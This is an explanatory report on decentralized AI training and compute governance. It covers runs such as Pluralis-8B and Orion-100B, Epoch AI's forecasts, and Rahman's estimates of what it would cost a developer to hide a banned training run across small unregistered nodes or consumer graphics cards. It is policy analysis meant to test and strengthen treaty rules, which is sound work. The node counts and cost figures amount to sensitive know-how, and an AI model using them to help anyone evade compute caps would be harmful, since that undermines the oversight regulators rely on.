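Pluralis Research splits each model across machines, so people with ordinary graphics cards can take part. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 nodes, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The run used about 2.6×10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total. Pluralis had trained models of about this size before, including one with volunteers in 2025.

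Nodes joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, so one or the other happened about every 45 minutes. The network still processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have, and its loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run. In smaller tests on a billion-parameter model, training tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between machines. Quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing ones. The run still depended on Pluralis to operate the program that admitted new nodes and the computers that saved copies of the model.

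The run that stopped after two days was Orion-100B, which the company Macrocosmos started in mid-2026. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes how the team split each of three replicas of a 100-billion-parameter model across 16 single-chip machines, using 48 A100 chips in five American data centres. Compression shrank the data passing between the parts of the model from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes per transfer. During its training phases, the system ran at about 65% of the speed of a conventional cluster with the same chips.

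Orion-100B processed only 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Covenant-72B's text, before the team stopped it to save money. The formula puts its training compute at about 6.6×10^20 FLOP. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, it would need almost four years to match Covenant-72B's token count. The run does show that a network of single-chip machines can hold a very large model. Cruz estimates that one Orion replica costs $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant peer. A participant could join Orion with one chip at $1.25 an hour.

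### Pooling attempts and finished models

INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect launched in April 2025, remains the largest reinforcement-learning run in Epoch AI's review. It used more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, a model pretrained by the Chinese company Alibaba. Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 409* that the project could increase the number of groups able to compete in advanced AI. But Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

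A contest on Bittensor trained a model through many separate runs instead of pooling hardware for one. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes how miners repeatedly downloaded the current best version of an 8.6-billion-parameter model, trained it further however they liked, and submitted the result. A submission replaced the best version only if it predicted a fixed sample of text better by a statistically reliable margin. Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, miners made 2,163 attempts, of which 203 succeeded.

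The final model scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, with less than an eighth of the parameters. Nobody has published which data the miners used, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from training on text that resembled the tests. The total compute is also unknown, which matters for a compute cap because each miner's training may be small while the total behind the finished model is large. The participants also need little bandwidth, since they pass on only the model, which is about 17 gigabytes.

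The table compares the pretraining runs with known token counts.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | about 17 peers at a time, each with 8 or more B200s | 67.1% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | approved participants | 24.2% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | up to 112 H100s | 32.7% |
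| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 nodes, mostly consumer cards | not reported |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6×10^20 | 48 A100s | not reported |

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI asked whether such networks could catch up with the leading companies. It found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while the largest conventional runs had been growing about 5 times a year. The largest decentralized pretraining runs, between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, were still about 1,000 times smaller than those behind models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

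> years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A gap of exactly 1,000-fold would close in five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold and would put the crossing in mid-2031.

Epoch AI expects the problem of slow connections to be solvable, but doubts that the networks can find enough hardware to keep growing that fast. It uses two earlier projects to judge how many chips a network might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. An AI network of that size could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network is far larger, because it pays its participants. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, and that much money could build a gigawatt AI data centre capable of training a model with 3×10^27 FLOP.

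From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer training, that their runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute. Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate of 20 times a year, but at that rate a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. Growth could last three to six years only if the hardware available to the networks also grows about five times a year. The shorter period strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized networks will not catch up with the frontier this decade.

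The Bitcoin figure is a very generous upper limit. It measures how much money people have invested in a network that pays them, and AI networks would need to offer similar rewards for years. Bittensor had trouble sustaining its rewards soon after its greatest success. According to BlockEden.xyz, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left the network on 10 April 2026, sold about $10 million of TAO and accused one of Bittensor's founders of controlling it centrally. TAO lost at least a fifth of its value within hours. Other miners restarted Covenant's three projects from the published code, so the network could survive the loss of its leading team.

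### What happened in 2026

A twentyfold increase during 2026 would have brought the largest run to at least 6×10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for runs that already existed. The record rose eightfold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than Epoch AI's figure for the frontier. Two runs can't establish a trend, and one large project could change the growth rate, but so far growth has been well below what the forecast assumed.

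Developers' plans were much more ambitious. After Covenant's departure, the miners who took over its main project announced a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. From June, they instead held the contest over the 8.6-billion-parameter model. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* is a copy of the starting point for a follow-up. It has 110 billion parameters, all still random numbers, but would use only about 7.3 billion of them for each token, so it would need no more compute per token than its predecessor.

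A modest conventional cluster can exceed the training compute of any of these networks. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned compute at 2.7×10^24 FLOP over about three months, more than five times that of Covenant-72B. The run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, which hold 792 chips in total. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reported a couple of weeks into the run that it was going "almost boringly well".

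The gap to the frontier also depends on which models count as the frontier. Covenant-72B used about 1,000 times less compute than a 5×10^26 FLOP run. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so some leading models used less than about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute. Anthropic's better algorithms and data probably account for much of the remaining difference in capability, and a decentralized network could adopt them if they became public.

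The relevant comparison for enforcing a compute cap is with the cap itself, not the frontier. Epoch AI points out that if regulators watch only large data centres, decentralized projects limit how small a model they can control. MIRI's plan caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and Covenant-72B's training used half that amount. If the record for decentralized training compute keeps rising fivefold a year, a network would exceed the cap within about six months of Covenant-72B's announcement, a date that has already passed, and would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028. A network the size of Folding@home could do 20 times the capped amount in 100 days.

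However, these runs were legal and public. Their organizers advertised for participants, published dashboards and paid people on a public blockchain. A network that had to hide would find it much harder to recruit, so neither Epoch AI's trend nor its comparison with Bitcoin would directly apply if such training were banned.

### Companies that link their own data centres

Large companies also split training between sites, mainly because no single site can easily supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, which would need more power than the largest American power plant can produce. The design places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. About 3.7 million chips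 would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, around 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

This design uses ordinary data-parallel training. Every site would compute for about five seconds and then exchange gradients in under a quarter of a second, which requires links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The signal would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the whole route. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The chips would cost another $150 billion.

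Companies have already tried splitting training between buildings or sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips divided between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. Microsoft is building a network meant to train models across several regions. SemiAnalysis forecast that Google would combine four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska into one gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

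Splitting a large run also protects it from hardware failures, as simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* showed. Still, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, since separate sites require more permits and engineering and add points of failure.

This kind of distributed training is much easier for a chip-tracking system to handle. Only a few companies can afford it, and governments know who they are. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's design would hold about 110,000 chips, and intelligence services could probably find a much smaller site. Long-distance fibre would also need permits and construction. MIRI's draft would already count such linked sites as one cluster.

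Inspectors would still have to add up the compute across sites. If a run were divided equally between 23 data centres, each site's records would show only about 4% of the total compute, so a company could exceed a cap without any single site appearing to do so. An authority with every site's records could calculate the total if the records identified which chips worked on the same model.

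## Whether a banned run could be split below the reporting threshold

To hide a banned run, a developer would need many small sites, each within the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unregistered. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what such a run would take. Robi Rahman works on the MIRI team that wrote the draft, so he was testing his own organization's plan. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the paper among six by the team at an ICML workshop that year.

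Rahman built a simulator of distributed training and concluded that a developer could exceed every compute threshold in force or under discussion without using hardware that must be registered. He estimates the cost at $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The first two estimates are fairly reliable, but the third is much less so. His claim that the resulting models would match current frontier models conflicts with his own figures.

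### The case Rahman modelled

In Rahman's scenario, a well-funded developer splits one pretraining run among nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents each. The nodes communicate at 100 megabits per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. The authorities search for the run using satellite images, power data and physical inspections. Rahman models only pretraining because it needs the most communication. He expects that a developer who gets that far could spread out the later stages of training more easily.

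The developer has up to 740 days. That limit comes from a formula that Epoch AI published in 2022 for the longest training run worth doing. While chips and algorithms keep improving and budgets keep growing, a very long run loses to a shorter one that starts later with better technology and more money. The break-even length is:

> T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as the natural logarithm of the growth factor. At present, hardware improves 1.37-fold a year, software 3-fold, and spending grows 3.5-fold:

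> 1 / (0.315 + 1.099 + 1.253) ≈ 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

MIRI's agreement would slow all three. After corresponding with its authors, Rahman assumed yearly growth of 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending:

> 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years, or 740 days

The more the agreement slows progress, the longer a secret run stays worthwhile. Most of the remaining growth is in software, so that length of time depends heavily on the draft's ban on algorithmic research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit would fall to about ten months, though the secret run would also start with better algorithms.

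### Three ways to count the same run

Splitting a run wastes some of its compute. Rahman therefore converts the operations that the chips perform into two smaller totals:

> local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η
>
> quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Local-equivalent compute is what a single cluster would need to do the same training. The efficiency η is a product of up to four factors:

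> η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first, η_H, covers replicas drifting apart between exchanges. Rahman sets it at 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the synchronization interval and α shrinks as the model grows. For a model of 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so synchronizing every 50 steps wastes about 9% of the compute. The second, η_comp, covers message compression, which he thinks wastes only 1%. The third, η_rep, covers averaging many replicas. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is usually the biggest source of waste. The last, η_act, applies only when a model is too big for one node, so several nodes must share it and send compressed activations over the internet at every step.

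The second conversion, χ, adjusts for models that are too small for the compute used to train them. Any amount of compute has a best balance between model size and the amount of training text, which researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study that measured it. A small node can hold only a small model, so a developer with a lot of compute has to overtrain, running far more text through the model than its size warrants. Quality-adjusted compute is the amount that a Chinchilla-optimal run on a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

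The 10^25 FLOP case shows how much the choice of measure matters. It uses 34 nodes, each with a peak speed of 31.7 PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP is 10^15 FLOP), and the published total implies that the chips achieve about 40% of that peak:

> 34 × 31.7 PFLOP/s × 40% × 740 days ≈ 2.8×10^25 operations performed
>
> 2.8×10^25 × 0.37 ≈ 1.0×10^25 local-equivalent FLOP
>
> 1.0×10^25 × 0.625 ≈ 6.4×10^24 quality-adjusted FLOP

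In this case the replicas synchronize every 19 steps, so drift and compression together waste only about 7% of the compute. Averaging 34 replicas causes nearly all the remaining waste.

Under a law that counts operations performed, the first of these totals would apply, and a developer would cross 10^25 FLOP with 13 nodes. The danger of the finished model depends more on the last total, which never reaches 10^25 FLOP in this case.

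### What each threshold would cost to pass

The table shows Rahman's cheapest design for each target at 100 megabits per second. He compares four of the targets with the training compute of well-known models.

| Target | Nodes | Local-equivalent FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Overtraining | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's cap) | 2 | 1.3×10^24 | 1.3×10^24 | 1.3× | $1.6 million |
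| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 3.4×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | 1.4× | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 (EU line) | 34 | 1.0×10^25 | 6.4×10^24 | 7× | $31 million |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 2.1×10^25 | 7.8×10^24 | 21× | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 3.8×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 | 26× | $441 million |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 6.6×10^25 | 1.9×10^25 | 31× | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 (California's line) | 4,706 | 1.0×10^26 | 2.1×10^25 | 51× | $3.8 billion |

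The costs are the price of the chips, roughly doubled to allow for servers and networking. They leave out buildings, electricity and staff.

Two nodes are enough to exceed MIRI's cap, mainly because the cap is low. A single unregistered cluster running at half its peak speed could exceed it in two years. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is even easier to break, because one node at Rahman's assumed speed would perform that many operations in about three months. A developer who started from a publicly downloadable model might therefore not need to split the run at all, though Rahman's paper does not examine this case.

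At 10^25 FLOP, the distributed run costs about three times as much as the same run in a single cluster. Slower connections raise the cost, eventually steeply. The hardware would cost $13 million at one gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. It would cost $31 million at the average American home speed in April 2026 and $34 million at the Chinese average. Latency hardly matters because each message takes minutes to send.

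The efficiency factors don't fully explain the jump to $3.8 billion at 10^26 FLOP. Rahman's design at that scale splits each copy of the model between nodes. The 4,706 nodes hold about 75,000 chips, while a single cluster could do the same work in 740 days with about 2,000. The design therefore needs 38 times as much hardware, but its stated efficiency of 0.39 accounts for a factor of only 2.5. The remaining factor of 15 is probably idle time, because nodes that share a model have to exchange data at every step, and over such slow links the chips would run at under 3% of their peak speed. In the 10-megabit case, which also splits the model, the unexplained factor grows to about 100, as one would expect if the chips were waiting for data.

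The two higher figures also combine existing laws with a limit on hardware that no government has adopted. An American rule proposed under Executive Order 14110 would have covered only clusters above 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. Under such a rule, a developer would have no reason to split a 10^26 FLOP run into small pieces. Rahman's $3.8 billion figure is the cost of crossing California's threshold if MIRI's much stricter register were already enforced.

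### Would the models match the frontier?

Rahman's table does not support his conclusion that distributed training on unregistered hardware can produce models "as capable as current frontier models." In the table, $3.8 billion buys the developer 2.1×10^25 quality-adjusted FLOP, which equals the estimate he uses for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023. Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, at 1.6×10^25. The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 according to Epoch AI, or about 24 times what the developer in Rahman's table gets.

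The $3.8 billion design costs more than 120 times as much as the $31 million design but provides only 3.3 times as much quality-adjusted compute. Most of the extra compute goes into repeatedly training models that are too small to use it efficiently.

Rahman argues that his quality measure is too harsh on moderate overtraining, because developers overtrain on purpose to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. That is a fair defence of the designs that overtrain by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4, and perhaps of the one that overtrains by a factor of 7, but it is hard to see how it could justify a factor of 51.

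A better argument for parity is that frontier developers now need less compute than they used to, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed. A secret developer with equally good algorithms and data might train a strong model with 2×10^25 FLOP. But it would need to know the leading companies' methods, and Rahman's simulator estimates only what the hardware can do.

His results are still a problem for MIRI's cap, because very good models have needed only a few times more compute than it allows. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at about 5×10^24. The $31 million design yields 6.4×10^24 even after the quality adjustment. A developer with 2025 methods who hid 34 nodes for two years would have enough compute to match the good open models of that year. That would be a large lead under a treaty that had halted everyone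 else at 10^24.

### How far the evidence stretches

Rahman fitted his efficiency factors to published experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. His designs have 91 to 250 billion parameters, and the largest have thousands of nodes, so he extrapolates the number of replicas by a factor of up to 250. He considers the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP, but thinks the extrapolations usually err on the pessimistic side.

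The replica penalty matters most, and Rahman and Epoch AI estimate it differently. Rahman's efficiency of 0.37 at 34 nodes means that the distributed run needs 2.7 times the compute of a single cluster. Epoch AI's trend implies a multiplier of about 2.0 at that size. On Epoch AI's numbers, the developer would need roughly 23 nodes, costing $21 million, to reach 10^25 FLOP. The gap widens with scale, and at 625 nodes Rahman's multiplier is 6.6 while Epoch AI's would be 3.5.

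The two estimates are less independent than they look, because both rely on the experiments of Charles and colleagues, who never used more than 8 replicas. More recently, Belilovsky and colleagues trained with up to 96 replicas and Horoi and colleagues with up to 128, so the 34 replicas in the 10^25 case are now within the tested range. Splitting a small model's training 96 ways multiplied the compute needed by more than eight with the standard optimizer, but only by about two with the best one. Rahman's figure of 2.7 for 34 replicas looks reasonable given these results. It is probably somewhat too high for a model of 160 billion parameters, because the penalty shrinks as models grow, but nobody has trained a model of that size with so many replicas.

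There is some evidence that overtraining does not make DiLoCo fall further behind ordinary training. When Charles and colleagues trained models on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of text, with up to four replicas, DiLoCo kept pace about as well as it had with the usual amount. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the Google team found that eight replicas matched ordinary training for mixture-of-experts models, which the earlier scaling tests had not covered. The largest of those models had 3.8 billion parameters active for each token.

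Rahman has weaker evidence for his 1% allowance for compression. He based it on Covenant-72B, which appeared after he had built the first version of the simulator. That run compressed its messages 146-fold, nearly ten times more than he had assumed, and he raised his default setting to 150-fold. But Covenant AI did not train a matching model by ordinary means, so it is unclear how much the compression hurt training. Rahman notes that the model matched Llama 2 70B with fewer training tokens, though this may be due as much to better data as to harmless compression. In Sarfi and colleagues' controlled tests of the same method on a much smaller model, quality fell quickly once the messages became small enough.

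Covenant's run also suggests that the simulator may understate how much data each node must download. Rahman's synchronization intervals are consistent with each node uploading one compressed message per round and downloading one, however many nodes take part. In the Covenant run, every peer downloaded the messages of all the peers whose work counted. For a model of 160 billion parameters, one message takes about 6 minutes to transfer at 100 megabits per second, so downloading one from each of the other 33 nodes in Rahman's design would take about three hours. A full round in that design lasts about 11 minutes. Averaging the messages centrally and compressing the result would avoid most of the traffic, but the effect on quality was not tested in the Covenant run. The nodes could also exchange messages less often. By Rahman's formula, an interval of about 320 steps would lower the run's efficiency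 only from 0.37 to about 0.35, so the extra traffic probably doesn't overturn the result at 10^25 FLOP. However, no one has combined such long intervals with such strong compression at that scale.

The estimate for 10^26 FLOP has more sources of error. Under conservative assumptions, compressing activations alone leaves a model shared among eight nodes with only 56% of its efficiency. At 2,000 nodes, this would put quality-adjusted compute 49% below Rahman's best guess. The Chinchilla formula behind the quality adjustment is also uncertain because it was fitted only to runs of up to 6×10^23 FLOP, and Rahman points out that the error could go in either direction.

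### Assumptions that favour the developer

Rahman names three assumptions in his model that are generous to the evader, and the first is an unlimited supply of good text. By the usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, the 10^25 case would need about 29 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 used, and the 10^26 case would need about 235 trillion. Rahman concedes that tens of trillions of unique tokens is more than developers have so far gathered from the open web. A developer who ran out would have to repeat text, which improves the model less each time, and the simulator doesn't account for this. The shortage hardly affects the cheapest case, which needs about 3 trillion tokens, but it makes the largest runs in the table look even less plausible.

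The second is patience, because every additional month gives an insider more time to report the run and an inspector more time to find a node. A cautious developer would therefore prefer to finish early. Rahman maintains that his designs would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even with six months instead of two years, but the cheaper ones would not. Six months is about a quarter of 740 days, so the two-node design would finish at about 3×10^23 FLOP, a third of MIRI's cap. The 34-node design would reach 2.5×10^24, which exceeds MIRI's cap but not the European threshold. Even the 101-node design, at $91 million, would reach only half of the European threshold.

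A developer could add nodes to make up for the lost time, but every extra replica lowers the efficiency of the others. Finishing a larger run in a quarter of the time therefore takes more than four times as much hardware. Rahman is right that a determined developer could still exceed MIRI's cap within six months, but doing so would cost somewhat more than the $6.3 million of his seven-node design, which would fall just short of the cap in that time.

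He also makes two less important assumptions, that all the nodes finish each round at the same time and that none fails. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 34-node design, with its 544 chips, would have a failure about once every four days, and methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can keep training when a node drops out.

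The risk of detection is harder to estimate. With 4,706 sites, the developer would have to buy about 75,000 chips, around 0.5% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025, and find people to install and maintain them. Rahman thinks purchases on the scale of his larger designs would be easy to detect if a private company made them in a market economy. That argument is much weaker for the 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP designs, which need 32 and 544 chips.

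### The memory limit

Rahman's results led MIRI to change its definition of a covered chip cluster, which had counted only computing speed. The amended version also requires registration of any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

A node's memory determines how large a model it can hold. In Rahman's designs, each parameter takes up about 14 bytes, since training stores several numbers for each one. The ratio of memory to speed varies widely among chips, so a node could stay under the old limit and still have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. The old limit therefore let a developer train larger models on each node, which reduces both overtraining and the need to split a model between sites.

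Under the new rule, the largest model that an unregistered node can hold drops from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. To get a better model than that, a developer must either overtrain one of that size, which wastes compute, or split a larger one across several nodes, which slows the run and lowers quality. Rahman calculates that matching the quality of the original design would take about five times as many nodes.

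In the paper, Rahman estimates the added cost at roughly 50% for a model of 10^25 FLOP. In a post for MIRI the month before, which summarized the research, he wrote that the change "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training frontier-scale models. The post may refer to larger runs, but he does not explain the difference. By either estimate, the cost rises much less than the number of nodes, because the memory limit allows fewer chips in each node.

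That post also said the change "closes the distributed training loophole", which is too strong. The nodes in the 10^24 and 10^26 cases already stay within 1,280 gigabytes, so the amendment does not change the $1.6 million and $3.8 billion estimates. It raises the cost only of designs in between that use nodes with more memory. The paper more carefully describes the limit as making evasion expensive and complicated, but still possible.

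Rahman mainly hopes the amendment will help because more nodes mean more sites to find and more people who might talk to whistleblower programmes. In April, he argued that a secret network would very likely be discovered, partly because it would need tens of thousands of nodes. None of the designs in the paper is that large. Even five times 34 nodes is only 170, and the run that breaks MIRI's own cap needs two.

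The amendment would place little burden on ordinary users. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, half the limit, and the rule doesn't count the kind of memory used in film studios' rendering machines. However, not every version of MIRI's plan includes the amendment. *Article II* of a related draft treaty, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines clusters by speed alone. A note to that text describes a limit, apparently the one of 16 H100s, as twice the level that the book called clearly safe. Returning to the book's level would not help much against the cheapest run, since a developer could replace two nodes with about four smaller ones for a similar price.

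## Consumer graphics cards and other hardware no registry covers

Rahman's designs all use data-centre chips, which inspectors could in principle track from the factory. Gaming graphics cards are harder to track because anyone can buy one in a shop. Scher and colleagues would ask governments only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and the fastest gaming cards are less than half that. At the speed machines have achieved in an internet training run, around 1,400 such cards could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year. The main obstacle to such a run is that each card has too little memory to hold a useful model.

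### How a gaming card compares with an H100

Nvidia's specifications give these figures for an H100, two top gaming cards and a popular mid-range card. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP per second.

| | H100 | RTX 5090 | RTX 4090 | RTX 4060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 990 | 419 | 330 | 60 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB | 8 GB |
| Memory speed (GB per second) | 3,350 | 1,792 | 1,008 | 272 |
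| Fastest link, both directions (GB per second) | 900 | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| Power | 700 W | 575 W | 450 W | 115 W |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Number equal to 16 H100s | 16 | 38 | 48 | 262 |

MIRI's definition counts a chip's fastest matrix arithmetic, which on the RTX 4090 comes from its tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices. The H100's 990 TFLOP/s is a tensor-core speed too. Nvidia also lists 82.6 TFLOP/s for the RTX 4090, but that is the speed of the card's general graphics units. Dividing the combined speed of 16 H100s by that figure gives about 190 cards, four times too many.

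MIRI says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An H100 is about 3 times as fast as an RTX 4090 and 16 times as fast as an RTX 4060. Enough RTX 4090s to match 16 H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts, twice as much as the H100s.

Measured speed seems to follow these specifications. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report by the think tank IAPS, estimates that data-centre chips would train large models about three times faster than consumer cards in 2025 and five times faster by 2035. It also finds top consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips, so they deliver three to six times more theoretical speed per dollar.

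Laptops with built-in AI processors add very little computing power. Microsoft requires at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its Copilot+ label, and about 790 laptops at that minimum would equal 16 H100s. Makers design these processors to run small models rather than train them.

### How much consumer compute there is

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much computing power people could pool from consumer graphics cards. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists this figure among those the policy debate still needs. Epoch AI's count of 15.7 million H100-equivalents includes only AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

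The total computing power of consumer graphics cards would be large on almost any assumption. If 100 million computers had a card like the RTX 4060, together they would equal about 6 million H100s, more than a third of Epoch AI's count. The number of owners who would lend their cards matters more. Folding@home had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues, who warn against converting its speed directly into AI training. The same number of modern cards would equal 17,000 H100s if all were RTX 4060s and 93,000 if all were RTX 4090s.

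Reaching MIRI's cap would take far fewer. Pluralis's 2026 run, in which most nodes had consumer cards, gives a measured speed:

> 2.6×10^22 FLOP ÷ (330 nodes × 40 days) ≈ 2.3×10^13 FLOP/s per node
>
> 10^24 FLOP ÷ (2.3×10^13 FLOP/s × 1 year) ≈ 1,400 nodes

That is half a percent of Folding@home's peak. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would need 140,000 nodes running for a year. Both figures are probably too low, since they assume that a larger network would be as efficient as Pluralis's and that the model is big enough to use the compute well.

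The closest published forecast covers bulk buying by a government or company. IAPS simulated a well-funded Chinese effort and concluded that it could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer cards over ten years, or about a third as many if the United States enforced its export rules better. Such a stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, but would probably provide at most a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips. IAPS therefore expects China to rely on gaming cards only if its own chip production disappoints. Unlike cards in volunteers' homes, these would sit in data centres, where they would be as conspicuous as any other large cluster.

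### What limits pooling

Training takes about 14 bytes of memory per parameter in Rahman's designs, so an RTX 4090 can hold a full replica of a model with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Under the usual rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters should be trained with about 5×10^20 FLOP, which is 1/2,000 of MIRI's cap. A thousand gaming cards, each holding a replica, would train such a small model far past that point and waste nearly all their compute.

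The owners would have to split one larger model across many cards. The model in Rahman's cheapest design for exceeding MIRI's cap has 91 billion parameters, and each replica would take up 54 RTX 4090s. Nobody has trained a model anywhere near that size on consumer cards; Pluralis's model had 8.6 billion parameters.

Home internet speeds matter when a model is split across cards, because the cards have to exchange activations at every step. Suppose a card holds 1.7 billion parameters, works at the speed of Pluralis's nodes and sends 4,096 numbers per token, as is typical for a model of 8 billion parameters. It would process about 2,250 tokens a second and need to upload about 300 megabits per second. In April 2026, the average upload speed was 57 megabits per second in the United States and 47 in China. The hundredfold compression that Pluralis reports would cut the requirement to about 3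 megabits per second, so upload speed is manageable if compression that strong keeps working for larger models.

Home computers also drop out often. If each of 54 cards were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 54 would be online together only 6% of the time. A network therefore needs spare cards for every part of the model, which means recruiting more owners.

Recruiting owners of consumer graphics cards probably requires payment, at least for the largest models. Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, notes in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that volunteer networks peaked at about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta alone planned to buy in 2024. He proposes paying contributors with shares in the model. The shares would be worthless if any participant could copy the whole model, and Long leaves the technical details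 of a system that prevents this to later work. But his comparison is with the computing power used for frontier models, and a few thousand owners might join a smaller run without pay. Long cites an earlier project in which volunteers with consumer hardware trained a model of 72.5 million parameters in 22 days, when a standard machine with eight data-centre chips would have needed over three months.

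### Training methods meant for small devices

Some researchers are trying to remove the memory limit by changing what each machine trains. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a model made of a stack of blocks, in which each worker trains a single block without waiting for the others. Ordinary training can't do this, because the correction for an early layer depends on every later layer. BlockTrain instead trains every block to recover the right answer from a version of it with random noise added. The first blocks learn to handle heavy noise and the later ones light noise. To produce text, the finished model starts from pure noise and passes it through the blocks in turn.

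The results so far are for tiny models, and none of the tests used a consumer card. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, a BlockTrain model trained on one data-centre chip reached a loss of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training in the same set-up. Six workers on a single machine reached 1.385. In the largest test over the internet, three data-centre chips at separate sites reached 1.811 after a much shorter run.

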